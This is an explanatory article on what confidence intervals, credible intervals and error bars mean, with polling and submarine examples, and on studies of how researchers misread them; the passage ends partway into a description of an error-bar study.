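# Confidence intervals and error bars: what they mean, how they are misread and how they are used

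## What is a confidence interval, and what does an error bar show?

A confidence interval is a range of values computed from data to estimate an unknown quantity. If a researcher drew many new samples and computed an interval from each in the same way, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true value. An error bar is a line on a graph that shows the uncertainty or spread around a plotted number. It often shows a confidence interval, but it can show other quantities, and its length can vary greatly depending on which one it shows.

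News reports use confidence intervals when they give a poll result as "plus or minus 3 points", and medical trials and physics experiments use them too. According to *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015), almost every introductory statistics textbook teaches them, and many prominent journals recommend or require them.

### From a poll to an interval

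Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 randomly chosen voters whether they approve of the government, and 520 say yes. The firm wants to know the share of all voters who approve, which statisticians call the parameter. The parameter is fixed but unknown, and the 52% from the sample is an estimate of it. Another sample of 1,000 voters would have given a slightly different estimate, perhaps 50.7% or 53.1%, so the firm needs some idea of how far such estimates tend to be from the parameter.

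Two measures of spread come in here, and their names are easy to mix up. The standard deviation describes how widely individual observations spread around their mean. Score each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and the standard deviation of the answers is √(0.52 × 0.48), or about 0.5. The standard error describes how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next. For an average of n independent observations it equals the standard deviation divided by √n, which for the poll gives

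√(0.52 × 0.48 / 1000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points.

To get a 95% confidence interval, the firm multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. It then subtracts the margin from 52% and adds it to 52% to get an interval from 48.9% to 55.1%.

The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem. Averages of many independent observations form a bell-shaped curve (the normal distribution) around the true mean, even when the observations themselves do not. Each voter's answer is a one or a zero, but the shares from a great many polls of 1,000 would form a nearly perfect bell. Lecture slides from Brown University give the curve's centre as the population mean and its spread as the standard error, σ/√n, where σ is the population's standard deviation. In any normal distribution, 95% of the area lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre,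 so about 95% of such poll results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the parameter.

This gives an interval around the estimate because, if the estimate lies within 3.1 points of the parameter, the parameter lies within 3.1 points of the estimate. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute this reversal to the symmetry of the normal curve. They also note that the formula needs the true share, which the pollster doesn't have, so the pollster uses the estimate instead and the interval's width varies a little from sample to sample. With 1,000 people and opinion near an even split, this hardly matters. If 540 people had approved, the margin would still have been 3.1 points. In a tiny sample it can matter a lot. If none of 20 people approve, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, which is plainly wrong.

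The firm can choose another confidence level by changing the multiplier. At 90% the multiplier is 1.645 and the margin shrinks to ± 2.6, while at 99% it is 2.576 and the margin grows to ± 4.1. With the same data, a higher success rate requires a wider range.

Shrinking the margin at the same confidence level takes a larger sample. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many people. A sample of 4,000 gives a margin of ± 1.5, and 16,000 gives ± 0.8. The formula does not include the size of the electorate, so a random sample of 1,000 gives about the same margin in a country of 300 million as in one of 3 million.

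### Neyman's definition

Researchers attached a "±" to their estimates well before anyone had a general theory of what it meant. Jerzy Neyman, then teaching statistics at University College London, remarked in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) that recent publications very rarely gave an estimate without its standard error. The habit rested on the idea that the true value would frequently lie within some multiple of that error, but the limits had no definite meaning unless the writer specified the multiple. Lehmann's memoir *Jerzy Neyman* (1994) credits him with rebuilding theoretical statistics in the 1930s around clearly stated mathematical problems with optimal solutions, in hypothesis testing, survey sampling and interval estimation.

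Neyman's definition runs as follows. Write θ for the parameter, and let L and U be two numbers that a fixed rule computes from the sample. They are the lower and upper confidence limits if

P(L ≤ θ ≤ U) = 0.95, whatever the true value of θ.

The final clause matters because the pollster doesn't know θ, so a rule that worked only when approval was near 50% wouldn't help. The 0.95 is the confidence level (Neyman called it the "confidence coefficient", and his own example used 0.99). In modern textbooks, the probability often only has to be at least 95%. A rule's coverage is the actual share of samples in which its intervals contain the parameter.

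In practice the statistician takes three steps:

1. Collect the data.
2. Compute L and U by the rule.
3. State that the parameter lies between L and U.

Suppose the firm repeats its poll 100 times in the same week, and true approval is exactly 50%. The original poll's interval, 48.9% to 55.1%, contains the true value. A repeat in which 491 of 1,000 people approve gives 46.0% to 52.2%, which also contains it. Another, in which 540 approve, gives 50.9% to 57.1%, which does not. The firm did nothing wrong in that poll and cannot tell from the poll itself that the interval misses. The parameter stays at 50% throughout, while the limits change from poll to poll. About 95 of the 100 intervals would contain it, though three or eight misses would not be unusual.

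The repeats can involve different questions. Neyman imagined a statistician who works through a thousand different problems, each with its own parameter, and still makes correct statements at the stated rate. He compared this statistician to the organiser of a game of chance, whose probability of winning stays the same however the gamblers bet. The success rate describes the rule for constructing intervals, and Neyman expressly refused to treat it as the probability that one finished interval, such as 48.9% to 55.1%, contains the true value.

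Many rules for computing an interval can have the same coverage. The firm could discard half its questionnaires and compute a valid 95% interval from the other 500, with a margin of ± 4.4, but this would be a worse rule than using all of them. As Morey and colleagues describe the theory, the better of two rules with equal coverage is the one that more often excludes false values of the parameter, which generally means shorter intervals.

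*Super Thinking* (2019), by the entrepreneur Gabriel Weinberg and the statistician Lauren McCann, includes statistics (chapter 5, "Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics") among its "mental models" for general readers, which the publisher describes as frameworks and shortcuts for solving problems. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, Weinberg and McCann note that about 68% of values in a normal distribution fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two, and they say this is useful because of the central limit theorem.

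That statement is right about the bell curve, with 1.96 rounded up to two. It fits Neyman's definition only if the "values" are estimates from repeated samples and the "standard deviation" is the standard error. A reader who misses this could conclude that 95% of voters lie between 48.9% and 55.1%, which makes no sense, since each voter either approves or doesn't.

### The link to significance tests

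A significance test rejects a hypothesis about the parameter when data at least as extreme as those observed would be rare if the hypothesis were true. By convention, "rare" usually means less than 5% of the time. If exactly 50% of voters approved, a poll of 1,000 would miss by 2 points or more, in either direction, about a fifth of the time, so with a result of 52% the test does not reject 50%. If 48% approved, the poll would have missed by 4 points. A miss at least that large happens only about 1% of the time, so the test rejects 48%.

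If we ran this test on every value from 0% to 100%, it would fail to reject those from 48.9% to 55.1%. These values make up the 95% confidence interval. Likewise, a 99% interval contains the values that a test with a 1% threshold would not reject.

For each possible value of the parameter, Neyman defined a "region of acceptance", a set of results that would occur with the chosen probability if that value were true. He proved that an interval contains a given value exactly when the data fall in that value's region. At the 95% level, the region for a true share of 50% runs from about 469 to 531 people approving, and the region for 48% from about 449 to 511. A count of 520 falls only in the first of these regions, so the interval includes 50% but not 48%. If every region has a 95% chance of containing the data when its value is true, the intervals must have 95% coverage.

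A value can pass the test without being the true one. Both 49% and 55% pass here, and they can't both be the true share. Morey and colleagues repeat a warning from Mayo and Spanos, who use the term "fallacy of acceptance" for accepting a value merely because it lies inside the interval.

### What an error bar may show

The old ambiguity of "±" is still present in graphs. A researcher who draws a bar through a point may mean one standard deviation, one standard error or a confidence interval, and the bars look alike on the page. For the poll, in percentage points either side of the estimate, they come out like this:

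| Error bar | What it describes | 1,000 people | 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Spread of individual answers | ± 50 | ± 50 |
| Standard error | Variation of the estimate between samples | ± 1.6 | ± 0.8 |
| 95% confidence interval | Range from a rule with 95% coverage | ± 3.1 | ± 1.5 |

The standard deviation bar would stretch from 2% to 102%, but a share can't exceed 100%. A standard deviation bar makes more sense for a quantity such as height, where a reader may want to know how much people differ. Collecting more data does not systematically shorten the bar, because a bigger sample doesn't make people more alike.

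The other two bars both concern the estimate, and confusing them is more dangerous because both look reasonable. Suppose the poll is drawn as a dot at 52%, with a horizontal line at 50% to mark a majority. A bar of one standard error runs from 50.4% to 53.6%, which is entirely above the line, so the government seems to have its majority. A 95% bar for the same poll runs from 48.9% to 55.1% and crosses the line. A bar of one standard error is in effect a confidence interval with a level of about 68%, so it would miss the parameter in nearly a third of repeated polls.

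For large samples, a reader can double the standard error to get the distance from the mean to either end of a 95% confidence interval. Laboratory studies with only a few measurements need a bigger multiplier because they estimate the standard deviation less reliably. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the multiplier is about 2.3 for a mean of ten measurements and 4.3 for a mean of three. Readers can't make the conversion if the caption doesn't say what the error bar shows.

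### What the margin of error leaves out

Neyman said his long-run guarantee holds only if the data follow the probability model that the statistician assumed. For the poll, the model assumes that people are drawn at random from all voters and that everyone drawn responds and tells the truth. According to the guide *Understanding polls*, the margin of error covers chance variation from that draw but not survey bias.

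Real polls depart from the model in several ways. The list a pollster samples from may omit some voters or include adults who will never vote. People who decline to take part may differ from those who agree, and more than 90% of the people sampled for election surveys don't respond. The wording or order of the questions can push answers in one direction, and respondents may understand a question differently from the person who wrote it.

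Elections offer a rare chance to measure the error in surveys, because the true result becomes known. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, to limit the effect of voters changing their minds. They calculated each poll's error as the Republican share of two-party support in the poll minus the Republican share of the two-party vote.

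The typical error, measured as the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error), was 3.5 points, about twice what most stated margins implied. This figure is easy to confuse with the stated margin for a poll of 800 people, which is also about ± 3.5 points. That margin is 1.96 standard errors, so it implies a typical error of only 1.8 points. The polls' typical error was therefore as large as the margin presented as a near-limit on their error.

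Intervals that should have contained the election result 95% of the time therefore did so for only 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that presidential polls did better because turnout may be easier to predict in those races and pollsters may put more money into them.

Pollsters could fix part of the gap by correcting how they calculate the margin of error. They weight their respondents to match the population, then often compute the margin as if they hadn't. For some leading polls, the weights alone should raise the standard error by 30%. Bias shared by polls of the same race is harder to fix. It averaged about 2 points in races for senator and governor and about 1 point in presidential races, and it favoured neither party overall. Averaging many polls of one race doesn't remove it.

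A bigger sample does not remove bias. If polls of 1,000 people are biased by 2 percentage points, their 95% intervals contain the truth about 76% of the time, close to what the study found for senators and governors. Quadrupling the sample without removing the bias halves the margin of error, and the narrower intervals contain the truth only about 28% of the time.

Doubling every stated margin would therefore be a poor rule. In the comments under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post revisiting the study, a reader objected that bias doesn't scale with sample size, and that small, carefully designed surveys often have less total error than very large volunteer surveys. One of the study's authors agreed that the factor of two was a convenient summary but problematic as a general principle. Another commenter described newer work on 6,375 polls from 318 Senate elections between 1990 and 2022,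 which found that errors tended to become smaller but more uniform.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues want pollsters to include the historical record of bias and excess variance in the margins of error they publish. They also point out that bias matters less when polls track change. If a firm's bias stays constant from month to month, it cancels out, so the firm can be wrong about how many people approve and still be right that the number is rising.

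## How does a confidence interval differ from a credible interval?

Suppose the poll of 1,000 voters has none of these biases, so the rule behind its 95% interval does have 95% coverage. Neyman would still not say that true approval has a 95% chance of lying between 48.9% and 55.1%. Morey and colleagues quote his 1937 paper on whether such a statement is justified: "The answer is obviously in the negative."

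His reason was that the limits are random only until the firm draws its sample. After that they are fixed numbers, as true approval always was, so nothing random is left for a probability to describe. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, illustrated the mistake with an interval from 1 to 3 and a parameter equal to 5. Putting those numbers into the definition gives the claim that 5 lies between 1 and 3 with probability 0.95, when the probability is zero. If the parameter were 2, the probability would be one.

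This argument depends on what "probability" means. For Neyman it meant a frequency in a long run of repetitions, a view that statisticians call frequentist. Many people use the word more broadly and would say that a coin that has already landed under someone's hand has a 50% chance of being heads, although the result is fixed. Bayesian statistics uses this broader meaning, so it can assign probabilities to fixed but unknown quantities. Its counterpart to the confidence interval is the credible interval, a range that contains the parameter with a stated probability, given the data, a model and a prior. The prior is the set of probabilities that the analyst gives to the possible parameter values before seeing the data.

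### Calculating a credible interval

Suppose a treatment succeeds in 9 of 10 independent trials, and a researcher wants to know its true success rate, p. The researcher starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable. Bayes's theorem then says to multiply the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the data if that rate were true. For nine successes and one failure, the second quantity is proportional to p⁹(1 − p). Rescaling the result so that the total probability is one gives the posterior distribution, which describes what the researcher should believe after seeing the data:

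posterior density = 110 p⁹(1 − p).

Statisticians call this curve Beta(10, 2). In general, Beta(a, b) is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end of Beta(10, 2) leaves a 95% credible interval from about 59% to 98%. (A confidence interval that inverts exact tests runs from about 55% to 99.7%.)

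The posterior also gives the probability that the true value lies in a range chosen in advance. Here, the success rate has a 68% chance of exceeding 80%. Confidence interval theory has no equivalent, because the limits are always calculated from the data. As an example of such a range, Morey and colleagues describe a Florida court that must decide whether a defendant's true IQ is below 70, the state's threshold for an intellectual disability that would rule out execution.

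Suppose a second researcher has good reason to expect a rate near one half and starts from a Beta(50, 50) prior, which puts about 95% of its probability between 40% and 60%. After the same ten trials, this becomes Beta(59, 51), with a 95% credible interval from about 44% to 63%, far below the observed rate of 90%. The two researchers disagree despite having the same data because ten trials provide little information compared with the second prior. After 9,000 successes in 10,000 trials they would nearly agree, with intervals of 89.4% to 90.6% and 89.0% to 90.2% respectively.

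A 95% credible interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average over parameter values drawn from the prior, but its coverage for a particular value can be much lower. If the true success rate were 90%, the second researcher's interval would never contain it, because even ten successes in ten trials would give an upper limit of only 64%. The 95% figure is therefore of little use if the prior is badly wrong.

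### When the numbers agree

In some problems the two methods give the same interval. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ, and the analyst uses a flat prior for the mean. The posterior is a normal curve centred on the sample mean, with a standard deviation of σ/√n, so both methods give a 95% interval of the sample mean ± 1.96 σ/√n. The poll comes close to this case. With a uniform prior, its 95% credible interval is 48.9% to 55.1%, the same as the confidence interval to one decimal place.

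The two intervals still mean different things. The confidence level is how often the limits would enclose a fixed parameter over repeated samples, while the credible level is the probability that the parameter lies between these particular limits. If the firm learned that nine other good polls that week put approval near 45%, a Bayesian would build this into the prior and get a lower interval. The 95% confidence interval from the firm's own poll would not change, but nobody who had seen the other polls should bet at 19 to 1 that it contains the true approval rate.

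### The lost submarine

The methods give very different answers in an example that Morey and colleagues adapt from a 1939 paper by the statistician B. L. Welch. A research submersible 10 metres long has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly in the middle, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a rope to it. Two bubbles reach the surface, each from a random point along the craft. The rescuers measure positions in metres along a line and want a 50% interval for the hatch's position.

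Every bubble rises within 5 metres of the hatch, so bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres mean the hatch could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6 metres. Bubbles at 0.5 and 9.5 metres must have come from near the two ends, so the hatch can only be between 4.5 and 5.5 metres.

The statisticians on board suggest several methods, including these:

- **Sampling distribution.** In half of all samples, the midpoint of the bubbles falls within 1.46 metres of the hatch, so the interval is the midpoint ± 1.46.
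- **Nonparametric.** Both bubbles rise on the left of the hatch a quarter of the time and both on the right a quarter of the time. In the other half of samples they straddle it, so the interval runs from one bubble to the other.
- **Bayesian.** With a flat prior, every location that the bubbles allow is equally probable, so the interval is the middle half of the possible range.

All three have 50% coverage over all samples, but they behave differently once the rescuers see how far apart the bubbles are:

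| Method | Interval for bubbles at 1 and 1.5 | Success rate at this spacing | Interval for bubbles at 0.5 and 9.5 | Success rate at this spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling distribution | −0.2 to 2.7 | 31% | 3.5 to 6.5 | 100% |
| Nonparametric | 1 to 1.5 | 5% | 0.5 to 9.5 | 100% |
| Bayesian | −1.1 to 3.6 | 50% | 4.75 to 5.25 | 50% |

When the bubbles are half a metre apart, their midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 9.5-metre stretch centred on the hatch. The nonparametric interval is 0.5 metres wide, so it contains the hatch in 0.5/9.5, or about 5%, of such samples.

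The chance that the hatch lies between 1 and 1.5 could be put at 50%, the success rate among all nonparametric intervals, or at 5%, the rate among those from bubbles half a metre apart. Both are correct long-run frequencies, and the interval belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many series with different frequencies, and knowing the frequencies isn't enough to choose which series to use. The statistician Ronald Fisher called a group like this a relevant subset if people can identify it from the data and its success rate differs from the overall rate.

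*Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (2021) treats the problem as one of betting. A bookmaker might offer even odds on every nonparametric interval because its confidence level is 50%. But when the bubbles are at least 5 metres apart, which happens in a quarter of samples, the interval always contains the hatch, so a customer who bet on it only in those samples would win every time. In the remaining samples, the interval contains the hatch only a third of the time. The paper concludes that a confidence level can serve as confidence in the observed interval if no such relevant subsets exist. This is a useful middle position, but it requires checking each method for relevant subsets.

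Morey and colleagues see only two general ways to avoid the contradiction. One is to follow Neyman and assign no probability to an interval once it has been computed. The other is to do as Bayesians do and condition on the observed data, which here include the distance between the bubbles.

### Three fallacies

Morey and colleagues use the submarine example to reject three common readings of confidence intervals. One, the "fundamental confidence fallacy", is to treat the confidence level as the probability that a computed interval contains the parameter. With bubbles at 1 and 1.5, the nonparametric interval lies entirely inside the sampling-distribution interval. If each interval had a 50% chance of containing the hatch, there would be no chance that it was in the part of the larger interval outside the smaller one, even though locations there fit the data just as well.

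The "precision fallacy" is the belief that a narrow interval shows precise knowledge. The nonparametric interval is narrower when the bubbles give less information about the hatch's position. It is 0.5 metres wide when the hatch could be anywhere in a 9.5-metre range, and 9 metres wide when the bubbles locate the hatch to within a metre. The sampling-distribution interval is always 2.9 metres wide, so its width doesn't show how precisely the bubbles locate the hatch either.

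A milder version occurs with ordinary data. A senior researcher and a PhD student each analyse half of an experiment with 50 participants. The student gets 52 ± 2 and the senior researcher gets 53 ± 4. Each half has 25 people, so the mean of the complete data must be 52.5, halfway between the two estimates. The student is therefore wrong to argue that the narrower interval deserves more weight.

The "likelihood fallacy" is the assumption that values inside a confidence interval are more plausible than values outside it. With bubbles at 1 and 1.5, the nonparametric interval excludes about 95% of the hatch's possible locations, though they are as plausible as the ones it includes. With bubbles at 0.5 and 9.5, both non-Bayesian intervals include places where the hatch can't be.

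Neyman's standard, which is how often a method excludes false values, doesn't rule out such methods. By that standard, a fourth method, which trims the impossible values from the nonparametric interval, beats all the others, including the Bayesian one. Yet it gives the interval from 1 to 1.5 for bubbles at 1 and 1.5, when the hatch is probably outside that interval, and also for bubbles at −3.5 and 6, when the hatch is certainly inside it.

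### The frequentist defence

Neyman wanted a rule for acting as if the parameter were inside the interval, which he called "inductive behavior". In a 1941 paper that Morey and colleagues quote, he called the process "devoid of any 'belief'" about the parameter's value. Such a rule suits an organisation that makes many similar decisions. One of his examples is a clinic that measures blood sugar in thousands of patients a year. If the clinic treats every patient's true level as lying inside that patient's 95% interval, it will be wrong for about one patient in twenty, whatever the patients' levels are. Neyman accepted that Bayes's theorem would improve the estimates if the clinic knew how true levels varied among its patients, but the clinic sees only measurements that contain error.

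He also accepted that two statisticians could use different valid rules on the same data and report contradictory intervals, such as 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. He said their client should learn the long-run properties of both rules and choose between them. That advice is reasonable for the clinic, but much less useful to rescuers who have one line to drop and can see how far apart the bubbles are.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1981) defended the theory against a charge much like the one about widely spaced bubbles in *In Defense of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Confidence Intervals*. She discussed a single observation that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ. An observation of 10 gives a 95% interval from 10 to 200. If θ cannot exceed 15, the interval shrinks to 10 to 15, which is certain to contain θ. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected to calling this a 95% interval.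 Mayo replied that the label is right because it describes how often the rule succeeds, and Neyman never offered it as the probability that one result is correct. Demanding such a probability, she argued, assumes that inference must produce one, which is the point in dispute. She added that a researcher who already knows the upper limit should use a rule that sets only a lower limit, which gives 10.53 to 15.

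This answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't explain how to interpret a single computed interval. Mayo (2018), in *Tour III Capability and Severity*, tries to address this by asking how severely the data have tested each claim. Suppose 25 measurements have a mean of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.2. If the true mean were only 0.2, about 97.5% of samples would have given a lower result, so the data are good evidence that the true mean is above 0.2. The same calculation gives 70% for the claim that the true mean is above 0.5 and 31% for the claim that it is above 0.7.

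In this example the figures match the probabilities that a Bayesian with a flat prior would give to the same claims. Mayo interprets the figures as measures of how well the data have tested a claim and rejects interpreting them as probabilities. Morey and colleagues suggest that readers who prefer frequentist methods explore this approach, but say they know of no comprehensive account of confidence intervals based on it.

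The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack replied more bluntly in *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018), accusing Morey and colleagues of quoting Neyman selectively. Schimmack argued that Neyman refused only to put a probability on a fixed number, and that a method's long-run success still justifies confidence in a single result, just as gamblers use long-run frequencies to judge one game of roulette. Schimmack is right that Neyman meant people to use intervals after collecting data, but Neyman's 1941 remark about belief counts against the rest of this reading. The roulette comparison also works only if nothing visible sets this game apart from the others, whereas the spacing of the bubbles visibly sets one sample apart from another.

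In the comments, one participant compared confidence intervals to a pregnancy test that is right 99.9% of the time. A reader objected that a positive result may still be unconvincing if pregnancy is rare among the people who take the test. If 10,000 people take it and only one is pregnant, about 11 will test positive, and ten of those results will be wrong. Interpreting a positive result therefore requires both the test's accuracy and the share of test-takers who are pregnant, which acts as the prior.

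### The cost of a prior

Schimmack's stronger objection is that researchers can choose priors to get the answer they want. He cites a dispute over the psychologist Daryl Bem's experiments on extrasensory perception, in which Bem's critics found only weak evidence with one prior and Bem found support with another. The treatment example shows how much the choice of prior can matter when there is little data. Morey and colleagues accept this drawback and ask researchers to report the prior with the interval, so that readers can object to it.

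A flat prior can still give an unreasonable credible interval. In a blog post about the paper by Morey and colleagues, the statistician Andrew Gelman imagines a study of a small effect on health that estimates an odds ratio of 3.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.2. An odds ratio of 3.0 means that the odds of illness are three times as high in one group as in the other. Gelman accepts this range as a confidence interval if the study's assumptions hold. With a flat prior, the same range becomes a 95% credible interval, which makes little sense because real odds ratios are much more likely to be near 1.1 than near 8.2. A reader who thinks the confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value is in effect using that flat prior, usually without knowing it.

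### How much this matters for ordinary data

Some readers of Gelman's post called the submarine example contrived and said no sane person would use those intervals. Another pointed out that the two approaches agree closely when the estimator uses the data efficiently and its results are close to normally distributed, as with many averages and percentages from large samples. Perezgonzalez (2017), in a commentary on the paper, suggests that the distinction may make no real practical difference if the analyst assumes an uninformative prior.

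Even with a large sample, a confidence interval can include impossible values if the method ignores useful information. With 100 bubbles, a 50% confidence interval around their mean would be about 0.4 metres wide. The two outermost bubbles would typically narrow the hatch's possible locations to a range of about 0.2 metres, so the interval would often include places where the hatch couldn't be.

Morey and colleagues also found a problem with a method that psychologists use to estimate how much of the variation in a result is due to differences between groups. They took three groups of ten people whose averages were more alike than chance would usually make them. The 68% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.01, which wrongly suggests that this small experiment measured the effect very precisely. A slightly smaller test statistic (0.174 instead of 0.175) reduced the interval to the single value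 0, while the Bayesian interval stayed much wider. The method keeps every value that its tests don't reject, and when groups are this alike, the tests reject almost every value. Its developer had warned that the interval's width is unreliable whenever a limit is zero, but Morey and colleagues found many published papers that reported such intervals without comment.

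## How often are confidence intervals and error bars misread?

Researchers who use confidence intervals in their own work do little better than untrained students at recognising what an interval means. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a paper questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students who had not yet studied statistical inference, 34 master's students who had, and 120 researchers, from PhD students to faculty, at three Dutch universities. At two of them, the team went from office to office, and almost nobody refused. They excluded two researchers for incomplete or contradictory answers, leaving 118.

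The questionnaire described a professor who runs an experiment and reports a 95% confidence interval for a mean, from 0.1 to 0.4. Respondents marked six statements true or false, where "false" meant that the statement did not follow logically from the professor's result. The instructions warned that all, several or none of the statements might be correct. By the team's standard all six were false, yet many people in every group accepted them:

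| Statement, in paraphrase | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The true mean has at least a 95% probability of being above 0 | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| 2. The true mean has less than a 5% probability of being exactly 0 | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| 3. The hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is probably wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| 4. The true mean has a 95% probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 50% | 59% |
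| 5. We can have 95% confidence that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| 6. In 95% of repeated experiments, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |

Statements 1 to 4 give a probability to a fixed quantity or to a hypothesis about it, which Neyman's theory does not allow. Statement 5 avoids the word "probability" but applies the 95% to one pair of limits, when it describes the method that produced them. Statement 6 describes repeated experiments but treats the limits as fixed, when they would change from one experiment to the next and the true mean would stay the same. The team left out the correct statement, which is that 95% of the intervals from repeated experiments would contain the true mean.

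On average, first-year students accepted 3.51 of the six statements, master's students 3.24 and researchers 3.45. Only three researchers (3%), eight first-year students (2%) and no master's students rejected all six. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would accept three statements on average and reject all six about 1.6% of the time, so the researchers did no better than chance.

Respondents also rated their own knowledge of statistics from 1 to 10. The researchers' ratings had almost no correlation with the number of statements they accepted (0.04, 99% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.27). The interval is wide, so the survey could have missed a modest benefit from greater knowledge.

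Reformers in psychology had promoted confidence intervals partly because researchers often misread significance tests. Hoekstra and colleagues modelled their questionnaire on one about significance tests, in which 70 academic psychologists accepted an average of 2.5 out of six false statements. That average isn't directly comparable with the one for confidence intervals, because the statements differ, but the results provide no evidence that intervals are easier to understand.

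### Were the statements really false?

Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, argued that some of the statements are true under other common meanings of "probability", so people who accepted them might understand intervals well enough. They reworded statement 4 as saying that if this sample is one of the 95% whose means fall relatively close to the true mean, then the true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4. They took "95% confident" to mean that a claim is picked at random from a collection of claims of which 95% are true, with nothing else to judge it by.

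Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, which went online before the comment reached print. They accepted the reworded statement 4 as true but called it trivial. A sample mean counts as "relatively close" exactly when the interval contains the true mean, so the new version only repeats the definition of a confidence interval. They rejected the shorthand because of the reference class problem, which the submarine example illustrated and which also affects everyday intervals for a mean. When the standard deviation is estimated from the sample, wide intervals contain the true mean more than 95% of the time and narrow ones less often.

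Morey and colleagues also reexamined the answers of 151 "non-students", a group that seems to include the master's students as well as the researchers. On Miller and Ulrich's reading, an informed person would accept statements 1 to 5 and reject statement 6, but only seven people (5%) did so. Statement 6, which both sides consider false, was accepted by 63%, and statement 5 by 53%. The most common response pattern, given by 11%, was to accept all six statements.

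The 5% figure comes from a strict test, since a respondent who shared Miller and Ulrich's reading but hesitated over statement 2 would fail it. Comparing statements 1 and 4 is more convincing. Every value between 0.1 and 0.4 is above 0, so if the true mean has a 95% probability of lying in that range (statement 4), it must have at least a 95% probability of being above 0 (statement 1). This holds whatever "probability" means, provided it means the same thing in both statements. Yet only 51% of the people who accepted statement 4 also accepted statement 1.

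Two researchers at the Complutense University of Madrid raised a different objection in 2016. If every statement in a questionnaire is false, they argued, researchers can't distinguish people with a mistaken belief from people who guess and tend to say yes. They added two statements that they considered correct and gave a Spanish version to 313 first-year students and 158 master's students. One added statement was that a claim placing the true mean between 0.1 and 0.4 has a 95% chance of being correct, and the other was that the data are compatible with a true mean in that range. Afterwards, 144 of the master's students marked the answers they would rather have left blank.

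First-year students had never heard of a confidence interval and, as one would expect, accepted the "correct" statements about as often as the others. Master's students were more inclined to accept the two correct statements overall, but neither stood out when the researchers looked at each statement separately. Eighteen master's students (12.5%) stood by none of their eight answers, and only 15 stood by all eight. Excluding the answers that students did not stand by raised the acceptance rates for both kinds of statement.

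The Madrid researchers concluded that the original survey had not shown a robust misinterpretation. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Improving the Interpretation of Confidence and Credible Intervals*, cited the same results as further evidence of widespread misunderstanding. The new data can't settle the disagreement, partly because the first extra statement is very close to statement 4. The Madrid researchers distinguish between the probability that a claim is true and the probability that the mean lies in a range, but Neyman refused to assign either probability after the limits had been computed.

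Together, the surveys are better evidence that people don't understand confidence intervals than that they hold any one false belief. About half of those who accepted statement 4 did not accept statement 1, though anyone who firmly believed that intervals give probabilities for the true mean would have accepted both. Most people also accepted statement 6, which they would have rejected if they had known Neyman's definition.

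### What students learn

Statement 5 is the hardest of the six to call a mistake, because many people learned it from a textbook. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers examined 23 introductory textbooks that Dutch universities used or publishers recommended. Twenty-one contained at least one of the fallacies that Morey and colleagues had described. Fourteen applied the confidence level to a single computed interval, and ten called the values inside an interval likely or plausible. Only four gave a correct definition.

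In a comment on *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals*, a post about the survey on Andrew Gelman's blog, a reader defended statement 5 by quoting a well-known textbook. The book uses "confidence" instead of "probability" to remind students that the randomness is in the sampling. Gelman replied that some valid 95% methods occasionally produce an empty interval, and that it makes no sense to be 95% confident in a statement known to be false. He added that saying "95% confident" is fine in many simple problems. A researcher who accepted statement 5 may therefore have been using a convention that works most of the time.

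Other misreadings are wrong under any choice of wording. In *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?*, Fidler (2006) questioned 180 first- and second-year psychology and ecology students in Australia. Only 16% knew that a larger sample makes an interval narrower, and 73% thought that a 90% interval is wider than a 95% interval from the same data. About a fifth thought a confidence interval was a range of individual scores. These students were beginners, so the figures can't be applied to working researchers.

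Fidler also asked the students to choose a description of a confidence interval from a list, and 22% chose the one she counted as correct, "plausible values for population mean". Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers would mark even that answer wrong, so any estimate of how many people misread intervals depends partly on how strictly researchers mark the answers.

### Comparing two error bars

Many readers of graphs judge whether two results differ by whether the error bars overlap. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) tested how well researchers make this judgement. They invited researchers who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two means with error bars. Participants adjusted the figure until they judged the difference to be just statistically significant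 at the 5% level. The right answer can be calculated, so the task avoids arguments about the word "probability".

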